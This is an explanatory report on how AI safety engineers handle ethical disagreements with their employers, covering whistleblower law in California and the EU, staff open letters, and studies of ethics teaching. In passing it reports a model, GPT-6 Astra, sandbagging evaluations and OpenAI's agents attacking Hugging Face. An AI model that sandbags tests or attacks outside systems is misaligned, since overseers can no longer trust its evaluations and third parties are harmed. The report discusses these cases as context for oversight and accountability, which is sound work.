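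Other people see an ethical problem but consider it somebody else's job, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes. One technology developer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics is a matter for whoever applies a technology, because its creator can't know how others will use it. A developer indeed can't foresee everything, but she chooses the data and categories, and a police officer who receives only a risk score can't easily correct a bad choice. *Excuses, Excuses*, a paper on the moral agency of AI developers, relates such arguments to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that each can deny responsibility for it. The studies it draws on suggest that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong community to examine their choices.

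Knowing policy sometimes helps an engineer who lacks time or authority. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners got support from their companies by pointing to existing or expected laws. If Dev loses an argument about fairness to patients, he might still win it by showing that the gap breaches a contract or a legal duty. This works best where the legal department already has influence. It can also backfire if the company creates a form or committee that satisfies the rule without changing the product.

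### Moral fatigue

Some practitioners become exhausted by ethical problems, especially when they keep raising the same ones without result. Margaret Mitchell, who had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told Heikkilä (*Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, 2022) that she had started "having regular breakdowns" and took medical leave. *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (IAPP, 2022) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who directed a similar team at Twitter, had also burned out badly at one point.

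More recent evidence is indirect. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners, who described competing pressures from ethical ideals and business demands. They often had to justify fairness work in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance figures. Many wanted more regulation because it would give them clearer standards. These competing pressures could wear people down, but nine interviews can't show how common they are or how often they lead to exhaustion.

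Overwork probably explains some of the exhaustion. Deng and colleagues found that researchers widely cite understaffing as a cause of burnout, since it forces people to go beyond their formal roles to keep responsible AI work going. More staff would relieve that part of the exhaustion but wouldn't help someone whose manager reads all her reports and ignores them.

Some companies have responded with extra pay and mental health support, which may help people cope but does not remove the cause. Training alone could even make moral fatigue worse. An engineer who has learned to recognise ten kinds of harm but can prevent only two may feel worse than she did before the course. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured fatigue before and after training, but a company could check it fairly cheaply.

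### Does this apply to safety teams at frontier developers?

No published study seems to have followed engineers on a frontier developer's safety team and recorded what happens to their ethical concerns. Mitchell's account comes close because Google trains frontier models, but she is one person, her team worked on ethics research, and the events she describes predate the current safety frameworks. People who resign or sign open letters also give inside accounts, though they are probably unhappier than their colleagues. Staff surveys would reach more people, but METR's work on research speed shows how hard it is to get accurate answers from surveys.

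Safety engineers are probably less likely to overlook the dangers their employer has told them to look for. Someone who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons doesn't need a surprising story to see that the model could hurt people. But she may be worse at noticing ordinary harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers only severe harm, so an engineer who applies it all day could miss that a safeguard treats chemists unfairly. The anti-trafficking interviews suggest that people with a worthy goal can still overlook such harms.

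When a safety engineer doesn't know what to do, it may be because nobody does. A data scientist who confuses two fairness measures can look them up, but OpenAI probably had no reliable way to catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging. Training can only teach methods that already exist, so it may be less useful to safety teams than to the practitioners in the 161 studies.

Safety engineers' time and rewards probably differ too. Responsible AI is often an extra task for people whose main job is something else, while safety engineers are paid to do safety work, though they can still run out of time. The short gap between OpenAI's warning about Astra and Astra's release suggests time pressure, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's engineers had to leave out anything they considered necessary.

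Companies' own rules provide better evidence of engineers' authority than any interview study does. OpenAI expects staff to stop an activity if they can't dismiss a serious security alert within 30 minutes, and they don't have to win an argument about ethics first. But the company doesn't give them the power to stop a model's release, on which even its Safety Advisory Group can only make a recommendation.

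## What can engineers do when they disagree with their employer?

An engineer who can't persuade her employer can report the problem inside the company, refuse the work, go to a regulator, speak publicly or resign. The law protects some of these steps much better than others, and her protection often depends on whether she can connect her worry to a specific rule. Staff at AI companies have also protested together, with mixed results.

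### From a conversation to a resignation

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to run a cyberattack test on every new model before release. An engineer on the evaluation team learns that managers plan to reuse the previous model's results so they can launch on time.

She would normally start by talking to her team. This takes little effort and may be enough, since her manager might not realise that the framework requires a fresh test. She can also ask to have her objection included in the written results, so that the people who decide on the release will see it. But most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and no general rule protects an employee who merely disagrees with her manager.

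Engineers can take a concern above their manager by filing a formal internal report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the process that California's SB 53 requires. Employers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and must send monthly updates to the person who reported. Officers and directors get a summary each quarter, unless they are implicated. A board that had heard only about the launch date could therefore learn that a test was skipped. Anonymity offers less protection on a small team, though. If only three people knew that test results had been reused, their managers can probably guess who complained.

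She could also refuse to sign off on the results. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but an employer can usually discipline someone who refuses a lawful task on moral grounds. Refusal has more effect when the people refusing are hard to replace. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine Google engineers had declined to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and that Google postponed the feature. A single evaluator has less power if her manager can ask a colleague to sign instead.

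An engineer can report her concerns to a regulator, which, unlike her colleagues, can investigate and seek penalties. Legislators wrote most of the protections described below for this kind of report. Neither California nor the EU requires her to report internally first.

A public statement reaches customers and voters directly, but it is legally much riskier. Confidentiality agreements often cover the facts that would make the statement convincing. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, but it is doubtful how far that protection extends to protests about a product's effects on other people.

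An engineer who resigns stops contributing to the work, but she also loses access to information and usually still has to keep the company's secrets. Resigning can also be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Few people could afford to do that, and a company can often replace whoever leaves.

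### What the professional codes ask

The ACM, a society for computing professionals, and the IEEE, a society mainly for electrical and electronics engineers, both put public welfare ahead of an employer's wishes. IEEE members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger it. They also promise not to retaliate against someone who reports a violation of the IEEE's code of ethics.

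The ACM's 2018 code covers the conflict in more detail. Under the code, computing professionals should report signs of risk, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. They should examine the situation first, because careless reporting can itself do harm. They should normally keep confidences, except for evidence that somebody has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, which they should disclose only to appropriate authorities. In the example, the code supports telling a regulator about the reused results much more clearly than it supports posting them online.

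Neither code does much to protect an engineer who follows it. The societies can discipline or expel members, but a software engineer doesn't need to be a member to work, and an employer that ignores the code faces no penalty. A civil engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge has more protection, because American states require a licensed engineer's approval for many such projects, and anyone who replaced her would also risk a licence by approving it. Software has no equivalent requirement. The American organisation that runs engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

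Licensing would strengthen the codes, but it would require agreement on what a competent AI safety engineer must check. Bridge inspectors know a good deal about how bridges fail, but AI safety engineers still lack reliable methods for some of their most important checks. For now, a code is mostly useful as shared language. "I can't sign this under the ACM code" may get more attention than "I'm uncomfortable", particularly from a manager who belongs to the ACM.

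### What California's law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. That probably includes evaluators and safeguards engineers, but probably not a designer who overhears a conversation about such a risk. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection, according to the California Legislature's analysis. This omission is significant because AI companies hire outsiders to test their models by attacking them.

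Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can also report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, even if it involves no immediate danger. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

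Engineers can report a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or fix it. According to the California Legislature, the company can't use a contract to prevent such a report. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although the office has to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An engineer who reports a violation to that office may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to any government agency.

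The table applies these rules to some invented concerns at a large developer. A court could disagree with any of the answers.

| Concern | Does SB 53 probably protect a report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its framework promises | Yes | Large developers must comply with their own frameworks |
| A published report plays down a catastrophic risk that staff have documented | Yes | The law bans materially false or misleading statements, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith |
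| A model gives expert help with biological weapons, and its safeguards don't work | Yes | This could be a catastrophic risk |
| A chatbot encourages delusions in vulnerable users | No | The harm is serious but probably doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk |
| The company signs a lawful military contract that the engineer considers immoral | No | The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government |

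The engineer with the reused results should therefore report a breach of the framework, which she can document, rather than try to prove that the model might kill 50 people. To report the breach, she has to know what the framework promises. A colleague who has the same technical worry but doesn't know the framework might report it as a vague danger and get less protection.

Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger federal protection, say that California protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. That is true of reports of danger, but they omit the separate protection for reports of violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the amendments that narrowed who is eligible. "Illusion" fairly describes what contractors got, but it is too strong for an evaluator who can show that her company broke its own framework.

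An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, she must first show that a violation was more likely than not, and the company must then prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. Courts can order the company to stop and may award her legal fees.

The second half of that rule matters because outsiders often can't tell why someone lost a job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her opposing a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The public record doesn't show who is right. Even if she was right about the product, ordinary child-safety concerns don't fit well into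 a law about catastrophic risk.

### What EU law protects

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, as long as they learned of the breach through work. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true.

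The EU Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also report directly to a national authority or to the AI Office, which opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. Unlike California's SB 53, the directive also protects public disclosure, but only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

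EU law mainly protects reports of breaches, but that may cover some dangers that seem to break no rule. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer in Paris who sees her employer ignore such a risk could probably describe that as a breach. It is less clear whether a colleague in San Francisco could rely on European protection for reporting the same facts, because each member state implements the directive through its own law.

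### What changed in late 2026

No new law protecting AI whistleblowers seems to have passed between September and early December 2026. Starting in January, the Illinois law from July will protect employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

Congress has considered a broader law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November. The bill would protect people from retaliation but would not pay them a reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission pays for some reports of securities fraud.

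The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who recognised the danger beforehand and warned the government. The wider standard could also protect people whose warnings turn out to be mistaken, but that is hard to avoid in a law meant to encourage early warnings.

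In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The bill's future was still uncertain on 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If Congress doesn't act before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that voters seemed to want action on AI but that the form it would take was unclear.

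### Four staff campaigns

Employees have more influence when they act together, but people can easily credit them with changes that had other causes. These four campaigns differed greatly in what staff asked for and how closely the outcome matched it.

| Campaign | Demand | Participation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and promise never to build warfare technology | About 4,000 signatures and around a dozen resignations | Google didn't renew the contract and published a narrower pledge on weapons, which it removed in 2025 |
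| "Right to warn", 2024 | AI companies should let staff criticise them over risks and report concerns anonymously | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No industry-wide agreement, though some later laws have similar aims |
| Pentagon dispute with Anthropic, 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Hundreds of staff at the two companies | OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement and revised it after criticism |
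| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development | 1,134 signatures at launch | No such tools yet, but a voluntary accord on safety controls |

Project Maven offers the strongest evidence that staff changed a decision. Employees asked for something Google could do by itself, and the head of its cloud business reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Employees weren't the only source of pressure, since academics and journalists had also criticised the project. The victory was also limited, because Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, other contractors continued Project Maven, and Google dropped its weapons pledge seven years later.

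In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements could cost departing staff their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI backed down within days. The "right to warn" open letter appeared on 4 June, so it can't have caused that reversal, though Kokotajlo was involved in both. The reversal seems to have come from a document that reporters could quote and one person who was willing to lose a fortune. California later required an anonymous internal channel, which resembles one of the letter's demands, but its legislators had already been working on a frontier AI bill in 2024.

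The Pentagon dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, the government moved to cut the company off. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to keep the same two limits. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, then added restrictions on surveillance. Customers and the press were also angry, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much its staff contributed to the revision. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over the agreement, but it remained in place. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, which let them contribute expertise without revealing their employers' secrets.

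Some of the most senior people in the industry signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", so it was hardly a protest against employers. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). A junior engineer at Anthropic probably risked little by signing a letter her company endorsed, and her signature is weak evidence of whether she would oppose her managers.

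*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. It asks for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development across the frontier, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, contrary to the headline on Gold's article. The signatories agreed on little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

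In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, a supporter, thinks this breadth was a strength because people could sign without sharing one view of the danger or wanting immediate action. That helps explain how the list grew to 1,224 names by the next day. But the breadth also means a government can't learn from the signatures which tools to build or when to use them.

Two months later, six companies signed the White House accord. They promised internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside auditors and board oversight, but the accord has no formal enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December, they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on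 Thursday* (2026). These measures might make models safer, but they don't give anyone a way to pace development across companies. The attack on Hugging Face and other break-ins had also increased the pressure on the government, so it would be wrong to credit the letter with the accord.

### Should employees have this much influence?

Safety engineers may see a dangerous test result months before anyone outside the company, and some know which doubts the published summary omits. A regulator that hears only from executives will miss some of this. Employees can also pressure a company in ways that outsiders can't, because it needs their skills and can't quickly replace a whole team.

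Engineers who publicly oppose their employer's decisions are not elected. When Google's staff objected to Project Maven, they were trying to influence what an elected government's military could buy, and many Americans would have disagreed with them. Their views may not be typical of their own companies either, because an open letter doesn't show how many employees declined to sign. Employees may also own equity, which gives some a financial reason to keep quiet and others a reason to favour rules that would hurt competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts. That warning applies to a letter that two leading developers endorsed, though it doesn't show that the signatories were insincere.

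Confidentiality makes these disagreements hard to resolve. An engineer who says publicly that her company ignored a dangerous result may not be able to publish the result, and the company may be unable or unwilling to show why it disagreed. Outsiders then have to judge by reputation. A regulator that can examine the evidence privately can judge better, which is a good argument for protecting reports to authorities more strongly than public statements. Reporting to a regulator works only if the regulator has enough technical staff and acts on what it learns.

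The public will still see very little of what employees report under SB 53. California exempts these reports from its public records law, which helps protect the people who make them. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports, but it will be hard to interpret. A year with no reports could mean that companies behaved well or that their engineers were afraid to complain.

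## How do engineers learn about policy and ethics, and does the teaching change what they do?

Engineers can learn about policy and ethics at university, through fellowships and certificates, in company training and on the job. Short university modules seem to make students more interested in ethics and more confident about handling ethical questions. The evidence that teaching improves decisions is much weaker, and no published study seems to have compared how trained and untrained engineers behave at work.

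Researchers who study ethics teaching can measure knowledge, attitudes, decisions in invented cases, or conduct at work, and it is easy to mistake one for another. An evaluator whose managers want to reuse an old model's test results may know that her company's safety framework requires a new test, think the requirement matters, and say in a questionnaire that she would object. She could still keep quiet when the launch is on Monday and her manager is standing at her desk. Attitudes are the easiest to measure, since doing so requires only a survey at the end of a class.

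### Where engineers can learn

A separate university course on ethics or technology policy usually lasts a term, which leaves time for moral arguments, law and long case studies. Such courses are common but often optional, according to the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, a collection of research on the university's own teaching. Students who don't take one can graduate without discussing the subject.

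Some universities put short ethics modules inside existing technical courses. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme is a well-known example. Toronto started a similar programme in 2020, in which computer scientists and philosophers design and teach the modules together. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* describes a typical module as two hours of class time plus preparation and graded work. Game design students learn how to make a game compelling, then discuss addiction and features that switch the game off automatically. Other students learn how databases delete records, then discuss when a company should agree to delete someone's data. The Toronto programme has more than 10,000 enrolments a year, though students who take several of these courses presumably count more than once.

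CS2023, the international curriculum guidelines from the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, recommends that every computer science student get 18 hours of class time on "Society, Ethics, and the Profession", as much as nine Toronto modules. The subject area includes privacy, intellectual property, professional ethics, computer crime and methods of ethical analysis. Universities don't have to follow the guidelines, and a student who gets all 18 hours may still learn nothing about frontier safety frameworks.

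Fellowships come closer to AI safety work. MATS, a research programme, pairs people with experienced mentors for about three months, mostly in technical safety but also in governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, has run three-month fellowships in which people do their own policy research. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks, often for a year or more. Fellows learn by doing the work under supervision, which is probably better preparation than lectures. But these programmes select from many applicants, so a fellow's later job in AI governance doesn't show how much the fellowship taught them.

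Professional certificates concentrate on rules. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one in AI governance, which covers AI laws, risk management and the oversight of AI systems. Candidates usually study on their own and take a multiple-choice exam. Skill in designing evaluations is neither necessary nor enough to pass.

Company training could fit the job best, because a developer can teach its own framework, its usage policy and whom to ask. Companies rarely publish the content of these courses or any test of their effects. The EU's AI literacy duty gives them a reason to offer some training.

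Engineers also learn from colleagues. *Learning about ethics and equity in engineering* identifies the workplace and professional organisations as important places for early-career engineers to learn about ethics. This learning can strengthen or weaken their commitment to ethics. Internships have narrowed some engineering students' sense of social responsibility and strengthened their loyalty to the company.

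### What students know and how they feel

Students can remember an ethics lecture and still struggle to apply it. *Integration of Engineering Ethics* describes lectures that students rated highly. In surveys, they reported being more aware of ethical issues and better able to deal with them. Their quiz and exam results were mixed. They recalled the material well soon after the lectures but did poorly when they had to apply it.

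Results over a whole degree are a little better. Jesiek and Claussen surveyed engineering students repeatedly during their studies and found modest gains in knowledge of ethics and in the ability to apply it to situations that required judgment. Students also get older and take internships during those years, so teaching may explain only part of the gain. Students who take a full-term ethics course don't always improve more in general ethical reasoning than students who take none.

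Attitudes change more readily. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that in the pilot of Harvard's programme, over 80% of students in every course, and over 90% in five of them, agreed that the ethics sessions were interesting. This helps a department judge whether students will tolerate the sessions, but it doesn't show that they learned anything. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive shifts in attitudes among 189 students surveyed before and after similar modules at Northeastern University. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards, but they had no control group, so other things that happened during the term could account for some of the change.

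In 2021, Diane Horton and colleagues in Toronto added two modules on contact tracing to an introductory programming course. Students had to argue for an assigned position, such as that of a health official or someone who cared most about privacy. Somerset's *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’* gives the results for 217 students who took the modules and a comparison group of 624 students in another course who didn't. Six survey questions measured interest in ethical issues and confidence in dealing with them, with a maximum total score of 42.

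| Average score out of 42 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the modules | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| Students without them | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

The difference in gains is about four points, or two-thirds of a point on each seven-point question, which is a decent effect for two modules. But Horton and colleagues didn't assign students to the courses at random, and women made up 24% of the students with the modules and 38% of those without. The students also rated themselves. A student who becomes more confident about spotting ethical problems may not spot more of them, and may become less willing to ask for help.

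More teaching may not add much. In a later Toronto study of students who had modules in several courses, the researchers concluded that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to keep attitudes and confidence high. The study didn't examine skills such as applying a safety framework, so it doesn't show that a few hours are enough to teach them.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

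*Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code helps software developers make decisions, as the ACM intends. The participants were 63 American students in a third-year software engineering course, who got extra credit for taking part, and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, recruited by a survey company.

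The researchers based most of their scenarios on posts in an online forum where programmers ask each other for advice, and adapted others from an earlier study of business students. They wrote 21 scenarios, tried them on nine graduate students, and kept 11. They preferred scenarios on which people had disagreed, because people would answer an easy question the same way with or without a code of ethics.

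Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. McNamara and colleagues told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The others heard only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Participants then read the scenarios in random order and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

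The code had no statistically significant effect on students' or professionals' answers to any of the 11 scenarios. McNamara and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, because 11 tests at the usual 5% level would have about a 43% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The result didn't change when they excluded the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

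Two scenarios resembled real scandals. In one, the developer could build software to cheat a regulator's test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In the other, the developer could either copy confidential data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

| Choice | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
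| Build the cheating software | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Stay at the office | 93% | 94% | 84% | 84% |

(McNamara and colleagues don't label the two answers on the cheating software in their results, but only one of them fits their statement that no student who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to build it.)

Almost every student already chose the cautious answer about the data, so the code of ethics could have improved few of their answers. The answers about the cheating software are more worrying. About 40% of the experienced professionals would have built it, and those who had seen the code of ethics were no less willing.

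The null result does not rule out a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points on a question that divided people evenly, and the correction for multiple tests made it less sensitive. For students, the figure is about 35 points. A code that changed one decision in ten would be worthwhile, but this experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

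The control group also got a reminder, a general statement about ethical standards, so the experiment can't show how the ACM's code compares with no mention of ethics at all. It also didn't test teaching, since nobody explained the code, practised using it or discussed a difficult case. Participants predicted their own behaviour, and they may act less ethically under pressure than they predicted.

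McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies of codes of ethics in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no significant effect. In one study of information systems staff, codes had little effect on computer abuse, while people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect.

### Stories may work better than principles

The most promising result in the McNamara experiment came from a final question about whether participants had recognised any news stories. Nineteen of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had chosen to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers hadn't assigned which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned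 the scandal.

The later experiment by Nahar and colleagues fits this pattern, since surprising stories helped developers think of more ways their own AI systems could hurt people. But that experiment measured how many harms participants could list, while McNamara's measured what participants would do. The stories may therefore help people notice a problem without making them more willing to refuse a manager's request. A stronger test would randomly assign developers to read a code of ethics, discuss a relevant scandal or do neither, then give them all the same decisions to make a month later.

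### Following students into work

In a 2024 study that took a first step towards measuring conduct, Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto asked whether students who had taken ethics modules were better at recognising ethical issues during industrial or research placements, and whether the modules had helped them deal with those issues. The results suggested that modules can have both effects, but the researchers wanted further assessment. Horton was more definite when the team won a prize, telling the university that they had evidence of students becoming better at spotting ethical problems in their jobs.

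The paper's caution seems more appropriate, because students' own reports of what helped them are weak evidence of what they would have done without the modules. The programme's website quotes a student who added accessibility features that nobody had asked for, and a data engineer who handled personal data more carefully. These are the changes a teacher would hope for, but the programme chose the quotations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute also describes an ongoing study that compares students who took modules with a control group over several years, including during placements. It should produce better evidence, although it also relies on surveys.

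An American project has followed engineering students into full-time jobs. Claussen, Jesiek and colleagues (2021) planned to compare the students' views of ethics with the views they held early in their careers. By 2024, the team had interviewed 29 engineers with one to three years' experience, about two-thirds of whom it had already surveyed and interviewed at university. In *Encounters With Engineering Ethics*, Jesiek, Stepback and colleagues report 52 ethical incidents from the interviews that had changed how someone thought or acted.

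One engineer, called Bart, tested chemical waste before it went into an incinerator. A sample from a delivery contained a lot of chlorine, which could have meant illegal emissions, but a sample from the tank feeding the incinerator looked roughly acceptable. Stopping would have cost money and might have annoyed management. His team modelled the worst case and concluded that the plant had probably stayed within its permit, but by then most of the waste had burned.

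Bart needed little philosophy to see the problem, but he did need to know the permit's limits, how far he could trust each sample, and whether he could stop the incinerator while he checked. A safety engineer who finds a worrying result during a training run is in much the same position. The interviews are a good source of realistic cases for teaching, but they weren't designed to compare people with different amounts of ethics training.

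### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could test whether training changes what engineers do by working with several AI developers. They would randomly assign half of the safety teams to receive training in January and the other half in July. They would assign whole teams because a trained engineer will probably share what she learned with her teammates. Companies should be more willing to agree because every team eventually gets the training.

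Between January and July, the researchers would compare work the teams had to do anyway. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had been trained could check whether evaluation reports gave the model version, described the limits of the test and avoided claims the test couldn't support. They could also measure how often and how quickly engineers took policy questions to the right specialist. They shouldn't rely only on the number of concerns raised, because engineers who report everything waste other people's time and may make serious cases harder to notice.

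If 40% of untrained engineers refer an important question correctly and training raises this to 60%, the study would need about 95 engineers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if members of a team tend to behave alike, and a single company might not have enough. The researchers should also record who has time to follow up a concern and the authority to stop work, because training could appear useless when the obstacle is a manager. A second check a year later would show whether the effect had lasted.

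### Testing one task

A manager doesn't have to wait for that study to test whether an engineer can do a particular job. If the job is writing the evaluation section of a system card, the manager could invent a small cyber evaluation, attach the relevant page of the company's framework, and give the engineer 90 minutes to correct a faulty draft of the section.

In the invented file, a model failed in all 20 attempts to break into a test network. The draft concludes, "The model cannot break into well-defended company networks."

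| What the author should know | Problem planted in the file | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Which system the team tested | The results come from an earlier version of the model | States this and asks whether the team can repeat the test |
| What counts as a failure | The model refused 12 of the 20 attempts | Reports eight real attempts and 12 refusals |
| What the test leaves out | The network had no defenders | Removes the claim about well-defended networks |
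| What the company has promised | The framework requires a test with safeguards switched off, but they were on | Points out that the required test is missing |
| What could help an attacker | The draft describes an unfixed software flaw | Removes the details and asks the security team about them |
| Which decisions belong to someone else | A product manager wants the card to state that the model is below a capability threshold | Supplies the evidence and refers the question to the framework's owners |

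The refusals leave only eight genuine attempts. If all 20 attempts had been genuine, independent failures, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With eight, it could be as high as 31%. An engineer who notices the refusals but leaves the draft's conclusion unchanged hasn't understood how much they weaken the evidence.

The manager should also include a sound claim that looks suspicious, to catch people who object to everything. An experienced evaluator and a member of the policy staff could mark the answers separately, without knowing who had taken a course. If the two markers disagree about what counts as a good answer, the company has found a problem with its instructions. A reasonable pass mark for working knowledge would require the engineer to correct the main conclusion and refer the threshold question. She could miss one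 of the smaller problems and still pass, and she wouldn't need to recite the law.

Testing the engineer on a different file three months later would show whether she had kept the skill. The manager can then compare the results with her real drafts and count the claims that reviewers have to correct. If she finds the planted problems but leaves similar ones in her own system cards, she may need a longer deadline rather than another course.

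## Should every safety engineer know policy, or should specialists?

Every safety engineer should know enough policy to notice when a rule affects their work. Most don't need much more, as long as someone with deeper knowledge reads the test plan and the final summary. A developer can also give an independent group the power to block a decision, which helps when the problem is commercial pressure rather than ignorance of policy.

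Wiese and colleagues treat it as an open question whether every safety engineer should know policy or whether teams should rely on specialists. They also warn that employers may have gaps in their understanding or focus too much on the short term, so job advertisements are not conclusive evidence of what engineers ought to know.

### Who defends each arrangement

Murali Rani and colleagues recommend a mixture. They want companies to expect responsible practice from people in every role, and to have leaders with both ethical and technical expertise and a review board that follows each AI project from start to finish. One practitioner they consulted thought that a board was more feasible in a large organisation, and that building an ethical culture would be easier.

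OpenAI's threat modeller role, which connects technical and policy staff, is closer to a pure specialist arrangement.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that independent parties, government assessors or both should examine how developers review and approve the work of AI agents. They work at Apollo Research, one of the organisations that assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. They want governments to know enough to order a shutdown in an emergency, but they don't propose giving the assessors a veto. The case for a veto is that without one, the person who wants to launch can do so over the reviewers' objections.

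### One mistake in each direction

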